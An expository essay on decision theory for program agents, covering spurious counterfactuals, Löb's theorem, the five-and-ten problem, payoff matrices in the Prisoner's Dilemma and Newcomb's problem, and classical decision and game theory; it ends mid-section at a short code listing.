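1. Suppose that A outputs 1 and that U is not 0. PA must then be consistent, because otherwise the universe would pay 0.
2. A outputs 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves that action 1 pays 10. PA also proves that A outputs 1, by following the run of A. So PA proves the supposition in line 1.
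3. A consistent system remains consistent if one adds something it already proves. So PA together with the supposition is consistent.
4. PA together with the supposition has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that.
5. PA therefore refutes the supposition, which means that it proves "if A outputs 1, then U = 0".

The length of this proof grows only with the logarithm of n. PA also proves "if A outputs 1, then U = 10", but any proof of this must be longer than n, because otherwise A would have found it and output 1. One way to get such a proof is to run A to the end, see that it outputs 2, and conclude that "A outputs 1" is false and therefore implies anything. The intuitively correct conditional may have only long proofs like this one, which rely on A not taking the action.

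According to the post, the fault is in line 2, the inference from A's output that the search succeeded. The search causes the output, so this step goes from an effect back to its cause. This is logically valid, but it isn't how we normally work out what an action would cause.

### Agents that know their search order

Benson-Tilsen studies when the misleading argument succeeds for an agent that looks for a payoff for each action separately, as NDT does. In the five-and-ten problem, the argument goes as follows:

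1. PA proves "if A outputs 5, then U = 5", and A finds this proof.
2. Suppose PA proves that A outputs 5. PA then proves that A doesn't output 10, so it also proves "if A outputs 10, then U = 0".
3. A finds the proof of "if A outputs 10, then U = 0".
4. A compares 5 with 0 and outputs 5.
5. So if PA proves that A outputs 5, then A does output 5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that A outputs 5.

Lines 1 and 3 require that the proofs exist and that PA can prove A's search reaches them before it reaches a proof of any other payoff for the same action. PA can't always prove this. If it could, the same argument with the two actions swapped would prove that A outputs 10, and PA would be inconsistent. So the argument works only if A has enough information about the order of its own search.

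Benson-Tilsen then gives A a search order simple enough to analyse. For each action, A has a list of possible utilities in a fixed order. It uses a halting oracle to check, in that order, whether PA proves that the action yields each utility, and it stores the first one confirmed. Once every action has a stored utility, A takes the action with the largest, breaking ties by a fixed rule. The payoff depends only on the action, and PA can always prove the true payoff.

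For each action, this agent can store only the true payoff or the first utility on the list. If PA proves both the true payoff and a false one for an action, it can prove any payoff for that action, so the oracle confirms the first utility on the list and the agent stops there.

From this, Benson-Tilsen derives a procedure that predicts the agent's choice from the true payoffs and the first utility on each list. If there are two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse action when the first utility listed for the better action is lower than both the worse action's true payoff and the first utility listed for the worse action. Otherwise, it takes the better action. The table shows the result for the five-and-ten problem, where the possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10 and the agent breaks ties by taking the $10.

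| | First utility listed for the $10: 0 | First utility listed for the $10: 5 | First utility listed for the $10: 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First utility listed for the $5: 0 | takes $10 | takes $10 | takes $10 |
| First utility listed for the $5: 5 | takes $5 | takes $10 | takes $10 |
| First utility listed for the $5: 10 | takes $5 | takes $10 | takes $10 |

Suppose A first tests the values 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10. If PA proved that A doesn't take the $10, A would store those values and wouldn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that A doesn't take the $10. The argument fails if A tests 10 first for the $10, because a proof that A doesn't take the $10 would then make A store 10 for that option and take it, so PA would have proved a falsehood.

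Benson-Tilsen also proves that only one kind of search order guarantees the best action whatever the true payoffs are. For every action, the agent has to start with the highest possible utility, or with a symbol ranked above every utility. He compares this with the chicken rule, which makes an agent take any action it proves it won't take. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm likewise tries the best outcome first.

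These results apply to an agent with a halting oracle and a simple search order that it knows. An agent with a time limit and a complicated search order might be unable to carry out the argument about itself, but nothing in the paper guarantees that it would choose well.

### Forbidding the dangerous step

The misleading series for the one-player game begins with a proof that X outputs a. A commenter on *Decision Theories* thought that a sensible prover would never produce this proof. When X examines b, it assumes that its output is b, so a proof that it outputs a would contradict the assumption, and a prover with consistent axioms should be able to avoid contradictions. On this view, LaVictoire was wrong to treat assuming an output and proving a conditional as the same procedure.

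But consistent axioms don't help if X adds a false assumption to them. If X in fact outputs a, the axioms together with "X outputs b" may well imply a contradiction, from which X can derive any payoff. Another commenter worked out that this applies to every action except the one X takes. X can derive a large loss for each of the others, which makes the action it takes look best. The argument doesn't depend on which action that is, so X could output any of them. The commenter concluded that LaVictoire's description of NDT is incomplete, though not necessarily faulty, because it doesn't settle what the agent will do. Benson-Tilsen's table supports this view, because the same agent takes either bill depending on the order of its lists.

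LaVictoire considers a direct ban, under which X may never deduce a statement of the form "X outputs a". He rejects it because of indirect self-reference, since X might deduce a harmless-looking statement about numbers that encodes its own output, and no program can recognise every such statement. In the one-player game, for example, the code returns 1 only if X outputs a, so "U = 1" means the same as "X outputs a". Extending the ban to all statements about U would make the module useless to NDT.

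The ban would not even block Demski and Garrabrant's argument. Their agent's formal system shows that A would output 5 if P were provable, then uses Löb's theorem to prove P. It doesn't need to prove "A outputs 5" first.

### Adding a little uncertainty

Demski and Garrabrant argue that uncertainty often doesn't protect an agent from spurious counterfactuals. These arise when an agent can be certain of its own output, and no real agent is certain of everything. It may know its source code perfectly, for example, but not the hardware that runs it. But an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case.

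An agent that is uncertain about its own action can have a well-defined expectation for each alternative, but the expectation may be absurd. In one example, an agent almost always takes the left path, and only damage from a cosmic ray could make it go right. It therefore associates going right with damaged circuits and their bad effects, so it always goes left, whatever lies on the right. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* similarly objects to inferring what an action would yield from the fact that the agent chose it.

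According to *A solution to spurious counterfactuals*, the usual remedy is to make the agent act at random with some small probability. Every action is then possible, so the agent can compare their average payoffs. This works in the one-player game. X gets $10 whenever it outputs b by accident, so b has the higher average.

It doesn't work so well if the world contains copies of the agent. In an exchange under *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev asked whether the copies would share one source of randomness or each have their own. This matters in Newcomb's problem, where the game runs the agent once to predict its choice and once to let it choose. Suppose the agent currently takes both boxes, but in each run it takes one box by accident 1% of the time.

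If the accidents are independent, taking one box does not affect the prediction, and the opaque box is full 1% of the time either way. With the payoffs used earlier, one box is then worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 on average, and both boxes are worth 0.01 × 101 + 0.99 × 1 = 2, so the agent keeps taking both, as a causal reasoner would. If the two runs share their accidents, one box is worth 100 and both boxes are worth 1, so the agent switches to one box. But a programmer can make the runs share accidents only by marking which parts of the world are copies of the agent, which NDT was supposed to discover by proof.

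A commenter on *Decision Theories* asked what a spurious counterfactual would have to look like to do harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Y always defects, so X gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. X will cooperate only if it has proved that it gets less than 0 for defecting, or exactly 0 if it breaks ties in favor of cooperating. But in the payoff matrix, X gets either 11 or 1 for defecting. X could reject any lower figure if it took its payoffs from the matrix instead of trying to prove them from the game code.

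## Being handed the payoff matrix: what it fixes and what it leaves

LaVictoire considers this repair last among the quick fixes in *Decision Theories*. X no longer tries to prove what it will earn. It proves only how the opponent replies to each of its own possible outputs, and takes the payoffs from a matrix that someone has supplied. If it can't prove a reply for every output, it still falls back on a Nash equilibrium strategy. The first two steps of the rule become:

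1. For each xᵢ, try to prove a statement of the form "if X outputs xᵢ, then Y outputs yⱼ" for some yⱼ.
2. If this succeeds for every xᵢ, look up each U(xᵢ, yⱼ) in the given matrix and output the xᵢ with the largest entry.

The tournament rules guarantee that a correct matrix exists, because each programmer's expected winnings depend only on the two outputs. Giving X the matrix solves its problem in the one-player game. The matrix lists 1 for a and 10 for b, and X has no opponent to reason about, so it outputs b without proving anything.

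Demski and Garrabrant's two characters, Alexei and Emmy, illustrate what X gains from being given the matrix. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, so he can treat the game as a function and pick the input that leads to the most reward. Emmy is part of her environment, so she has no such function, and her own choice is just another fact about that environment. The matrix puts X partly in Alexei's position by giving it a function from pairs of outputs to payoffs, but X still has to work out Y's output by reasoning about a world that contains X.

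### Why a defector can't win X's cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Y's programmer would most like X to cooperate while Y defects, which pays Y 11 and X nothing. With a correct matrix and a valid inference module, this can't happen:

1. Suppose that X outputs C and Y outputs D.
2. A valid module proves only truths, so the reply it proved for C is D. The matrix entry is 0.
3. The reply it proved for D may be spurious, but it is either C or D, so the entry is 11 or 1.
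4. Both numbers are larger than 0, so X outputs D, which contradicts line 1.

The fallback doesn't help Y either, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium. So X always gets at least 1. LaVictoire wrote, more cautiously, that he couldn't see how to make Y exploit X in a "straight-up Prisoner's Dilemma".

The original NDT agent lacks this protection, because it can act on a payoff that doesn't appear in the matrix.

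X can still cooperate when doing so gives it more utility. It cooperates only if it has proved that Y plays C if X plays C and D if X plays D, because otherwise D would have the larger entry. The statement about C is true, so Y also plays C and X gets 10.

A similar argument gives a minimum payoff in any game. Whatever X proves about Y, the entry it looks up for an action is at least the smallest number in that action's row. X then takes the action with the largest entry and receives that entry. So if X proves a reply for every action, its payoff is at least

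max over x of (min over y of U(x, y)).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lowest payoff is 0 in the row for C and 1 in the row for D, so playing D guarantees at least 1. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, every row contains a −1, so no throw guarantees more than the worst payoff. Suppose Y always throws Rock, and X proves that if X throws Rock, Y throws Paper; if X throws Paper, Y throws Scissors; and if X throws Scissors, Y throws Rock. All three conditionals are true if X throws Scissors, since the first two then have false antecedents. Each conditional gives X a payoff of −1, so if X breaks ties in favour of Scissors, it loses every round.

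### False conclusions about the opponent's reply

LaVictoire names two remaining problems. X has to trust the matrix it is given, and even with a correct matrix it could take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defect against a copy of itself. The table shows how X could make these mistakes. "C → D: 0" means that X has proved "if X outputs C, then Y outputs D" and found a payoff of 0 in the matrix.

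| Game | Intended conditionals | Result | Misleading conditionals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 1 → 1: 100, 2 → 2: 1 | one box, 100 | 1 → 2: 0, 2 → 2: 1 | both boxes, 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy | C → C: 10, D → D: 1 | C, 10 | C → D: 0, D → D: 1 | D, 1 |

The two misleading conditionals for Newcomb's problem together amount to "P leaves the opaque box empty", which is true because X takes both boxes and P's module is valid. In the game against the copy, the corresponding conditionals amount to "the copy defects", which is also true. Once X has proved such a statement, its comparison is the same as the dominance argument. In both games X gets the minimum payoff of 1, which it could have had by ignoring its opponent.

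A commenter on *Decision Theories* compared this to a causal decision theorist who knows that the predictor has recognised him as one. The theorist proves that the opaque box doesn't contain the million, so taking both boxes is the obvious choice. The commenter considered this "just tragic" rather than inconsistent.

Whether X makes the mistake depends on how it searches. The intended conditionals about the copy have short proofs, so an agent that lists proofs by length may well find them first. We can say exactly when the oracle-based agent that Benson-Tilsen analyses fails. He doesn't discuss opponents or given matrices, but his argument also applies to them if X has a list of possible replies for each action and stores the first one that the oracle confirms.

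Suppose X tests the reply D first when it examines C. If PA proved that X doesn't output C, every conditional beginning "if X outputs C" would be provable, so X would store the reply D and look up a payoff of 0. Both payoffs in the row for D are larger, so X wouldn't output C. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that X doesn't output C, and X defects against its copy. If X tests the reply C first, it cooperates. The order in which it tests replies to D makes no difference.

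### A third option

The protection against defectors also depends on the Prisoner's Dilemma having only two options. A commenter on *Decision Theories* proposed adding a third, "nuclear holocaust", which gives both players −1 if either chooses it. X's payoffs, with N for this option, are as follows.

| | Y outputs C | Y outputs D | Y outputs N |
|---|---|---|---|
| X outputs C | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| X outputs D | 11 | 1 | −1 |
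| X outputs N | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every row now contains a −1, so the minimum payoff falls from 1 to −1. Suppose Y defects and X proves these statements:

- If X outputs C, then Y outputs D. The entry is 0.
- If X outputs D, then Y outputs N. The entry is −1.
- If X outputs N, then Y outputs D. The entry is −1.

The matrix is correct in every cell. X outputs C and gets 0, while Y gets 11. The first statement is true because Y defects, and the other two are true because X outputs neither D nor N.

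The fallback is also less safe. If both players output N, neither gains by switching alone, so this is a second equilibrium besides mutual defection. LaVictoire's rule allows an arbitrary choice of equilibrium, so X may output N.

Benson-Tilsen's kind of agent can cooperate with a defector in this game. Suppose Y's entire code is "output D". When X examines D, it tests the reply N first, and when it examines C, it tests the reply D first.

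1. Suppose PA proves that X doesn't output D. Every conditional about D is then provable, so the oracle confirms the reply N and X stores −1 for D.
2. PA proves from Y's code that Y outputs D, so X stores 0 for C.
3. Since 0 is larger than −1, X doesn't output D.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if "X doesn't output D" is provable, then X doesn't output D. By Löb's theorem, it proves that X doesn't output D.
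5. X therefore stores −1 for D. It stores 0 for C and −1 for N, so it outputs C.

X's search order causes this mistake, and Y does nothing to bring it about. In this model, X could avoid the mistake by first testing, for each action, the reply that gives it the highest payoff, and it can read that order from the matrix. An agent that has no oracle and searches proofs in order of length would probably be safe against this Y too, because "Y outputs D" has a very short proof.

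No one in the discussion showed that an opponent could force the mistake on an agent with a well-behaved search. The commenter who proposed the third option was writing about a slightly modified NDT agent, and said only that such an opponent couldn't clearly be ruled out. LaVictoire imagined misleading a module that, like a chess program, follows the most promising lines of proof first. He had no strong intuition about how to mislead one that checks every proof up to a given length.

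Someone who controls X's proof search can force the mistake, though. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev's malicious program supplies proofs about payoffs, but the same method works for proofs about replies. Let T be the conjunction of the three statements listed above, and suppose Y always defects. If T is provable, the supplier finds a proof, and X checks it and outputs C, which makes all three statements true. By Löb's theorem, T is provable. gRR's game doesn't help here, because X's payoff in it depends on what the game can prove about X, which a matrix of outputs can't represent.

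Y could also make a real threat. Suppose Y outputs D if it can deduce that X outputs C, and N otherwise. If X can prove that this deduction succeeds whenever X outputs C, then X proves the same statements as before about how Y replies to C and D. But now "if X outputs D, then Y outputs N" describes what Y's code does. X outputs C and gets 0, which is the most it can get against this opponent.

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) discusses a version of the game in which the third option lowers both players' payoffs by 100. It quotes Yudkowsky's view that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, unless its opponent will accept a loss to punish particular decision algorithms. He adds that an agent gains from being able to respond to offers of mutually beneficial trade, but not from being able to respond to threats.

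A "rock" that always outputs D gets 1 against an unconditional defector, and X does worse because of its spurious conclusion. Against the threatening program, the rock gets −1 and X gets 0, but a programmer has a reason to submit that program only if agents like X give in to it.

### Why X can't check the matrix

Everything so far assumes that the matrix is correct. LaVictoire says that X depends on its values "being given to it by authority", because it can't safely deduce them from the game code. X can check an entry only through a conditional of the form "if X outputs x and Y outputs y, then U = u". Only one pair of outputs occurs in a round, so for every other pair the antecedent is false and the conditional is true whatever number u is.

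Suppose someone gives X the matrix on the right for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It has one wrong entry.

| Outputs of X and Y | What the game pays X | Given matrix |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | 10 | 10 |
| C, D | 0 | 0 |
| D, C | 11 | 11 |
| D, D | 1 | −5 |

Y always defects, and X correctly proves that Y outputs D whatever X does. X looks up payoffs of 0 for C and −5 for D, so it cooperates, which is the better choice for a defector. X gets 0 and Y gets 11.

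If X tries to check the wrong entry, it has to consider "if X outputs D and Y outputs D, then U = −5". This conditional is true because X outputs C, so a valid module can't refute it. X may also prove from the game code that U = 1 for the same pair of outputs. The two conditionals are consistent, and together they imply only that X and Y don't both output D, which is correct.

Playing the round doesn't expose the error either, because X gets the 0 listed in the matrix for C against D. The result would match any matrix with 0 in that cell, whatever the other three cells contained. In a game with n outputs for X and m for Y, one round leaves nm − 1 cells unchecked.

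X could apply a stricter test and accept an entry only if it finds a proof of the corresponding conditional. But if both programs halt, PA can prove which outputs they produce, and so can prove conditionals that assign any payoff to any other pair of outputs. Such proofs may exceed X's length limit, in which case X might find only the correct payoff. X's choice would again depend on which proofs its search reaches, as in the original NDT.

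If an entry in the given matrix is too high, X may act on it and reveal the error. For example, if the matrix listed 12 for mutual defection, X would defect and get 1, so "if X outputs D and Y outputs D, then U = 12" would be false. If an entry is too low, X may avoid the action that would reveal the error.

Whoever supplies the matrix can therefore steer X to any action, provided X can prove Y's reply to each one. The supplier enters the correct payoffs for the action it wants and fills every other row with lower numbers. X takes that action and gets the listed payoff. Slepnev's proof supplier could also steer an agent to any action, but it needed Löb's theorem, while the matrix supplier needs only a few wrong numbers.

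The tournament organisers wrote the game code, so they could publish a correct matrix for each game. X would then choose as well as its conclusions about Y allowed. But it could not tell the organisers' matrix from one written by Y's programmer.

The fallback also depends on the matrix. In the given matrix, X's best reply to D is C, because 0 is larger than −5. If the matrix lists Y's payoffs correctly, defecting is still dominant for Y, so the only equilibrium is for X to cooperate and Y to defect. X would therefore output C even if it could prove nothing about Y. The original NDT agent has the same weakness. To find an equilibrium, X must also trust the payoffs listed for Y, which it doesn't have to do when it can prove how Y replies.

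A valid proof establishes something true, but X can still have the wrong payoff for an action. A matrix can be true as a list of material conditionals even if only the entry for the outputs that occur is correct. To be right about actions X doesn't take, the matrix must also give the payoff the game code would return for every other pair of outputs. In the example with −5, X's proofs are valid and its matrix is true in the weaker sense, but X loses because the matrix is wrong about D. In the misleading series against the copy, every entry is right, but X loses because of what it has proved about the copy's reply.

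### Can X read the matrix off the game code?

LaVictoire's claim about authority drew an obvious objection in the comments on *Decision Theories*. The commenter who proposed the third option had first suggested changing NDT for the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The modified agent would output an action as soon as it proved, for some amount u, that this action yields at least u and every other action yields at most u.

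The commenter argued that such an agent would quickly prove "if X outputs D, then U is at least 1". If it then proved that cooperating yields 0, it would defect at once. LaVictoire replied that this assumed the agent would prove the bound on D before it proved any spurious claim that D yields less. He thought the argument relied on an authoritative payoff matrix, which X couldn't safely calculate for itself.

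The commenter asked why X couldn't "read off" the matrix from the program that describes the world. LaVictoire answered that the NDT agent in the one-player game tries to do this and fails. He added that there are ways to read the matrix correctly, but they amount to what one does to implement causal decision theory.

The commenter later found a different fault in the modified agent. The agent can also quickly prove that cooperating yields at least 0. If it then finds the spurious claim that defecting yields −1 before it finds that cooperating yields exactly 0, it cooperates.

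The objection about reading off the matrix is still partly right. Under the tournament rules, anyone who knows the two outputs can easily calculate the payoffs, so the game code contains the information X needs. More computing power wouldn't help X extract that information by proving conditionals about what the players output, because an outside mathematician who knew both outputs could prove such conditionals with any payoffs in the cells that don't occur.

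LaVictoire's argument therefore applies only to agents that check payoffs in this way. A different program could, for example, verify the payoff matrix by replacing the calls to X and Y in the game code with fixed outputs and calculating the resulting payoffs.

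## Doubt about payoffs in decision theory and game theory

Most theories of rational choice don't require an agent to derive its payoffs. They start from a payoff table, as the agent with a given matrix does, but they differ in what they assume about it.

### Acts, states and outcomes

Leonard Savage set out the classic framework in 1954. It represents a decision as a table in which each row is an act and each column is a possible state of the world. An act and a state together determine an outcome, which has a utility. The agent assigns a probability to every state, and an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by these probabilities. X's payoff matrix has the same form, with the opponent's outputs as the states.

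Because the same probabilities apply to every row, the states must be independent of the acts. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam, who uses "will pass" and "won't pass" as the states. Suppose passing is worth 10 and an evening of fun is worth 1. Studying then yields 10 or 0, and not studying yields 11 or 1, so not studying dominates. But if studying raises the chance of passing from 20% to 90%, studying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while not studying is worth 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.

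The student can fix the table by choosing different states: she passes either way (20%), she passes only if she studies (70%), or she fails either way (10%). In these states, studying yields 10, 10 and 0, and not studying yields 11, 1 and 1, so the averages are again 9 and 3. But each state is a claim about what would happen under both acts, so the student needs conditionals about an act she won't perform, just as X does.

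### Two tables for Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the states can be either the contents of the opaque box or the accuracy of the prediction. The table shows X's payoffs for each way of defining the states.

| | Box full | Box empty | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Both boxes | 101 | 1 | 1 | 101 |

Taking both boxes dominates if the states are the contents of the boxes, but neither act dominates if the states are whether the prediction is right. Suppose the prediction is right with probability p whatever the player does. Taking one box is worth 100p and taking both is worth p + 101(1 − p) = 101 − 100p, so taking one box has the higher expected payoff if p is greater than 0.505.

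Both ways of defining the states satisfy some version of the independence requirement. The act can't affect the contents of the box, which are already fixed, but it is strong evidence about them. The probability of a right prediction is the same for both acts, but the act does affect whether the prediction is right. If the box is full, for example, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong. The payoffs alone don't determine whether causal or probabilistic independence matters.

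Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory replaces the probability of each state with its probability given the act. In his textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum regards this as an improvement on Savage because it allows the states to depend probabilistically on the acts. With Jeffrey's formula, both sets of states give 100p for taking one box and 101 − 100p for taking both. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the probability of S given A is P(S and A) divided by P(A), which is defined only if P(A) is not zero. So an agent that is certain it won't perform an act can't use the formula to evaluate that act.

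### Payoffs as counterfactuals

Causal decision theory asks what would happen if the agent performed the act. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, build their theory on conditionals of the form "if I were to do a, then c would happen". The utility of an act A is the sum, over all outcomes O, of

P(if A were performed, O would result) × V(O),

where V(O) is the value of the outcome.

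In Newcomb's problem, the act doesn't cause the prediction. If the box is full with probability q, taking only that box is worth 100q and taking both is worth 100q + 1. The player should therefore take both, whichever set of states we use.

Some causal theories do need the right states. David Lewis's version uses the plain probability of each state, as Savage's does, but requires the states to be full hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts. The forum post *Decision theory and partition dependence* asks for a case in which unsuitable states would change the recommended act. Newcomb's problem is one, because Lewis's formula would recommend taking only one box if the states were "prediction right" and "prediction wrong".

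One objection to causal decision theory is that one-boxers end up richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial reconciliation in which it is rational to become disposed to take one box, although taking one box is irrational. A programmer who accepts causal decision theory could therefore still submit a one-boxer to the tournament, since P reads the program before it moves.

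The theory also depends on how we read the counterfactuals. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that in ordinary English we sometimes reason back from an effect to its cause. Somebody who always sleeps eight hours might truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. On this reading, "if the player took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty" is true, and the player should take one box. The article still allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate a reading that excludes such inferences. The philosopher Kevin Dorst, however, argues that anyone drawn to their approach must either accept a theory closer to evidential decision theory than it first appears, or stop explaining causal decision theory in terms of counterfactuals.

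Gibbard and Harper's formula also assumes that each act would have a definite outcome. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow shows that without this assumption the formula can permit a sure loss. Suppose somebody offers you a bet on a coin toss that costs $100 and pays $1 if you win. You would lose either $99 or $100, but if it is indeterminate which, "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false. Each has probability zero, so the formula values the bet at 0 and permits you to take it. Lewis and Brian Skyrms avoid this by assuming only that each outcome would have a definite chance, and Howard Sobel and James Joyce allow even the chances to be indeterminate.

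Material conditionals cause the opposite problem, because too many of them are true. Suppose a program in the one-player game assigns probability 1 to outputting b. It then also assigns probability 1 to both "if it outputs a, its payoff is $1" and "if it outputs a, its payoff is $10". If the formula uses these conditionals instead of counterfactuals, it values a at 1 + 10 = 11 and b at only 10.

Robert Stalnaker's account of counterfactuals is meant to be more selective than the material conditional. On his account, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C is true in the nearest possible world where A is true. This works for a person, who could have reached for a different box. But the output of a deterministic program on a fixed input is a mathematical fact, so it is the same in every possible world. If A is true in no world, the conditional is true whatever C is. Every counterfactual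 about an action that a program like X doesn't take would therefore be true, just like the corresponding material conditional.

Critics also complain that academic discussions often treat the probabilities of counterfactuals as known, without explaining how an agent could work them out. Judea Pearl's causal models offer a method based on a graph of which variables affect which others. To evaluate an act, one sets its variable to the chosen value, ignores whatever normally determines it, and recalculates the variables downstream. But somebody has to supply the graph. For X, the graph would have to show whether P's output depends on X's, which is part of what NDT tries to discover by proof.

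### Utilities and preferences

Gibbard and Harper's formula also needs a value for each outcome. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) says that people who apply decision theory often take probabilities and utilities as given and calculate which act is best, an approach he calls the naive view. The orthodox view of Savage and Jeffrey instead starts with the agent's preferences among acts. It shows that if these preferences satisfy certain axioms, ranking acts by expected utility reproduces them for some probability function and some utility function. On the usual interpretation, these functions merely describe the preferences.

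This affects what counts as a mistake. On the orthodox view, if an agent's preferences don't match a calculation of expected utility, then the probabilities and utilities in the calculation aren't the agent's own. The agent with the wrong payoff matrix cooperated with a defector because the matrix listed −5 for mutual defection instead of 1. Someone who knew only its choices could say that it really values mutual defection at −5, and so chose correctly. The tournament excludes this interpretation, because X is supposed to maximise its programmer's winnings, which the game code determines. NDT therefore belongs with what Easwaran calls the naive view.

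Easwaran defends a version of that view. He objects that a representation theorem gives no reason to think the probabilities it constructs are the agent's actual degrees of belief. His theory starts with probabilities, utilities and a restricted dominance principle, then adds cases in which an agent ought to be indifferent between two acts. If an agent ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, it ought to prefer A to C. The theory explains how utilities can justify preferences, but it still takes the outcome of each act in each state as given.

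### Games with uncertain payoffs

Game theorists have studied players who don't know the payoff matrix. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes three cases. In the classical games for which John Nash proved an equilibrium exists, both players know the matrix exactly. In John Harsanyi's games of incomplete information, the matrix is random, and both players know its probability distribution. In Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas's 2006 model, the players know only that the matrix belongs to a certain set.

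Suppose X knows that Y will defect and that cooperating pays 0, but isn't sure whether mutual defection pays 1 or −5. If it pays 1 with probability r, defecting pays r − 5(1 − r) = 6r − 5 on average. So X should defect if r is greater than 5/6.

In most games, a player must also consider what the other player believes about the matrix, what the other thinks the first player believes, and so on. Harsanyi represents all of a player's information by a "type". Each player knows their own type and has probabilities for the other's. A strategy assigns an action to each type.

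Types can be used to study what happens when the game is almost, but not quite, common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who have to coordinate in one of two possible games when only one of them learns which game it is. The payoffs in the table illustrate Rubinstein's argument.

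| | Game a | Game b |
|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 2 each | 0 each |
| Both play B | 0 each | 2 each |
| One plays A, the other B | 1 for A, −3 for B | 1 for A, −3 for B |

Game a has probability 3/4. Player 1 learns which game it is. In game b, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's, and each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Any message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent, and this number is the player's type.

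1. In game a, player 1 plays A, which pays more than B whatever player 2 does.
2. Suppose player 2 receives nothing. Game a is then about 99.7% likely, and in game a player 1 plays A, so player 2 plays A.
3. Suppose player 1's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message got lost, with probability 0.01, or the confirmation did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case player 2 plays A. So B pays player 1 at most about −0.51 on average, while A pays at least 0. Player 1 plays A, despite knowing that this is game b.
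4. Suppose player 2's computer has received and confirmed one message but heard nothing more. It is slightly more likely that the confirmation got lost than that player 1's reply did. If the confirmation got lost, player 1 is in the position described in line 3 and plays A. So player 2 also plays A.
5. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

In game b, the computers send 100 messages on average, including the one that gets lost. Both players usually know that it is game b, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. They still play A and get 0 each. If game b were common knowledge, they could both play B and get 2 each, and neither would gain by switching.

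The result also depends on each player being confident that the other follows this reasoning. In game b, if player 1 thinks that player 2 plays B with probability s, then B is worth 5s − 3 and A is worth s, so player 1 should play B if s is greater than 3/4. Player 1's estimate of s could be that high because, for example, most people would play B after a hundred messages. A program that reads its opponent's code might not need this chain of beliefs. If X can prove that Y outputs B, X only has to know that it is playing game b.

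### Worst-case methods

A player who has no probabilities for the possible matrices can prepare for the worst one. In the robust games of Aghassi and Bertsimas, each player chooses the strategy with the highest worst-case expected payoff across the possible matrices. If mutual defection may pay either 1 or −5, the worst payoff against a defector is 0 for cooperating and −5 for defecting, so X cooperates. This makes X easy to exploit, because Y's programmer only has to convince X that the entry might be −5.

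*Distributionally Robust Game Theory* applies the worst-case method to probability distributions instead of single matrices. If X knows only that the probability r of the correct entry lies between 0.85 and 0.95, the worst case for defecting is 6 × 0.85 − 5 = 0.1, which is more than 0, so X defects.

In *Robust games*, Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2017) extend Aghassi and Bertsimas's model to a broader class of payoff functions and apply it to a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms each decide how much to produce. They find that the robust game differs significantly from the version without uncertainty. They also see the robust approach as justifying epsilon-Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

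### Uncertain and underivable payoffs

These methods don't solve the naive agent's problem, because each possible matrix has a definite payoff in every cell, including the cells for actions that nobody takes. The players are uncertain which matrix is correct, but it is clear what it would mean for each one to be correct. NDT doesn't explain what it would mean for a payoff to be correct in a cell that doesn't occur. In this sense, X can't derive the matrix, even if it is certain about the game code.

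Harsanyi's approach treats the two possible payoffs for mutual defection, 1 and −5, as competing hypotheses, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1. NDT can express them only as material conditionals about mutual defection, which don't compete because both are true if X cooperates. If X is certain that it will cooperate, it must give each conditional probability 1.

Worst-case reasoning has the same difficulty. If X builds its set of possible matrices from the payoffs it can prove, a proof that it won't defect removes any lower limit on the payoff for defecting.

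Probabilities and bounds do help when X may have read the wrong code, a problem that no improvement in its logic could solve. Suppose mutual defection gives each player 1 in the code X reads, but the organisers run another version that deducts 6 from each player if both defect, so the true payoff is −5. X could work out every cell of the first version correctly and still have the wrong matrix, because nothing it proves about that code would show which version the organisers run. But if X assigns the deduction a probability above 1/6, it can use the earlier calculation and cooperate with a defector.

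LaVictoire's tournament rules out this kind of error by giving the programs the code that determines their payoffs. Firms in a real duopoly have to estimate demand and costs, so their payoffs would remain uncertain even if they could predict each other's decisions perfectly.

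## Reading the payoff matrix by substitution

In the second part of his series, LaVictoire has X compute its payoffs instead of proving conditionals about them. He wanted X to base its choice only on statements that are in some sense independent of what it outputs. So X substitutes a constant x for the call to X and a constant y for the call to Y in the game code, then works out what the modified program returns.

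### Two games, line by line

Three lines of code are enough for the one-player game:

```
1  x = X()
2  if x == a: return 1
3  if x == b: return 10
```

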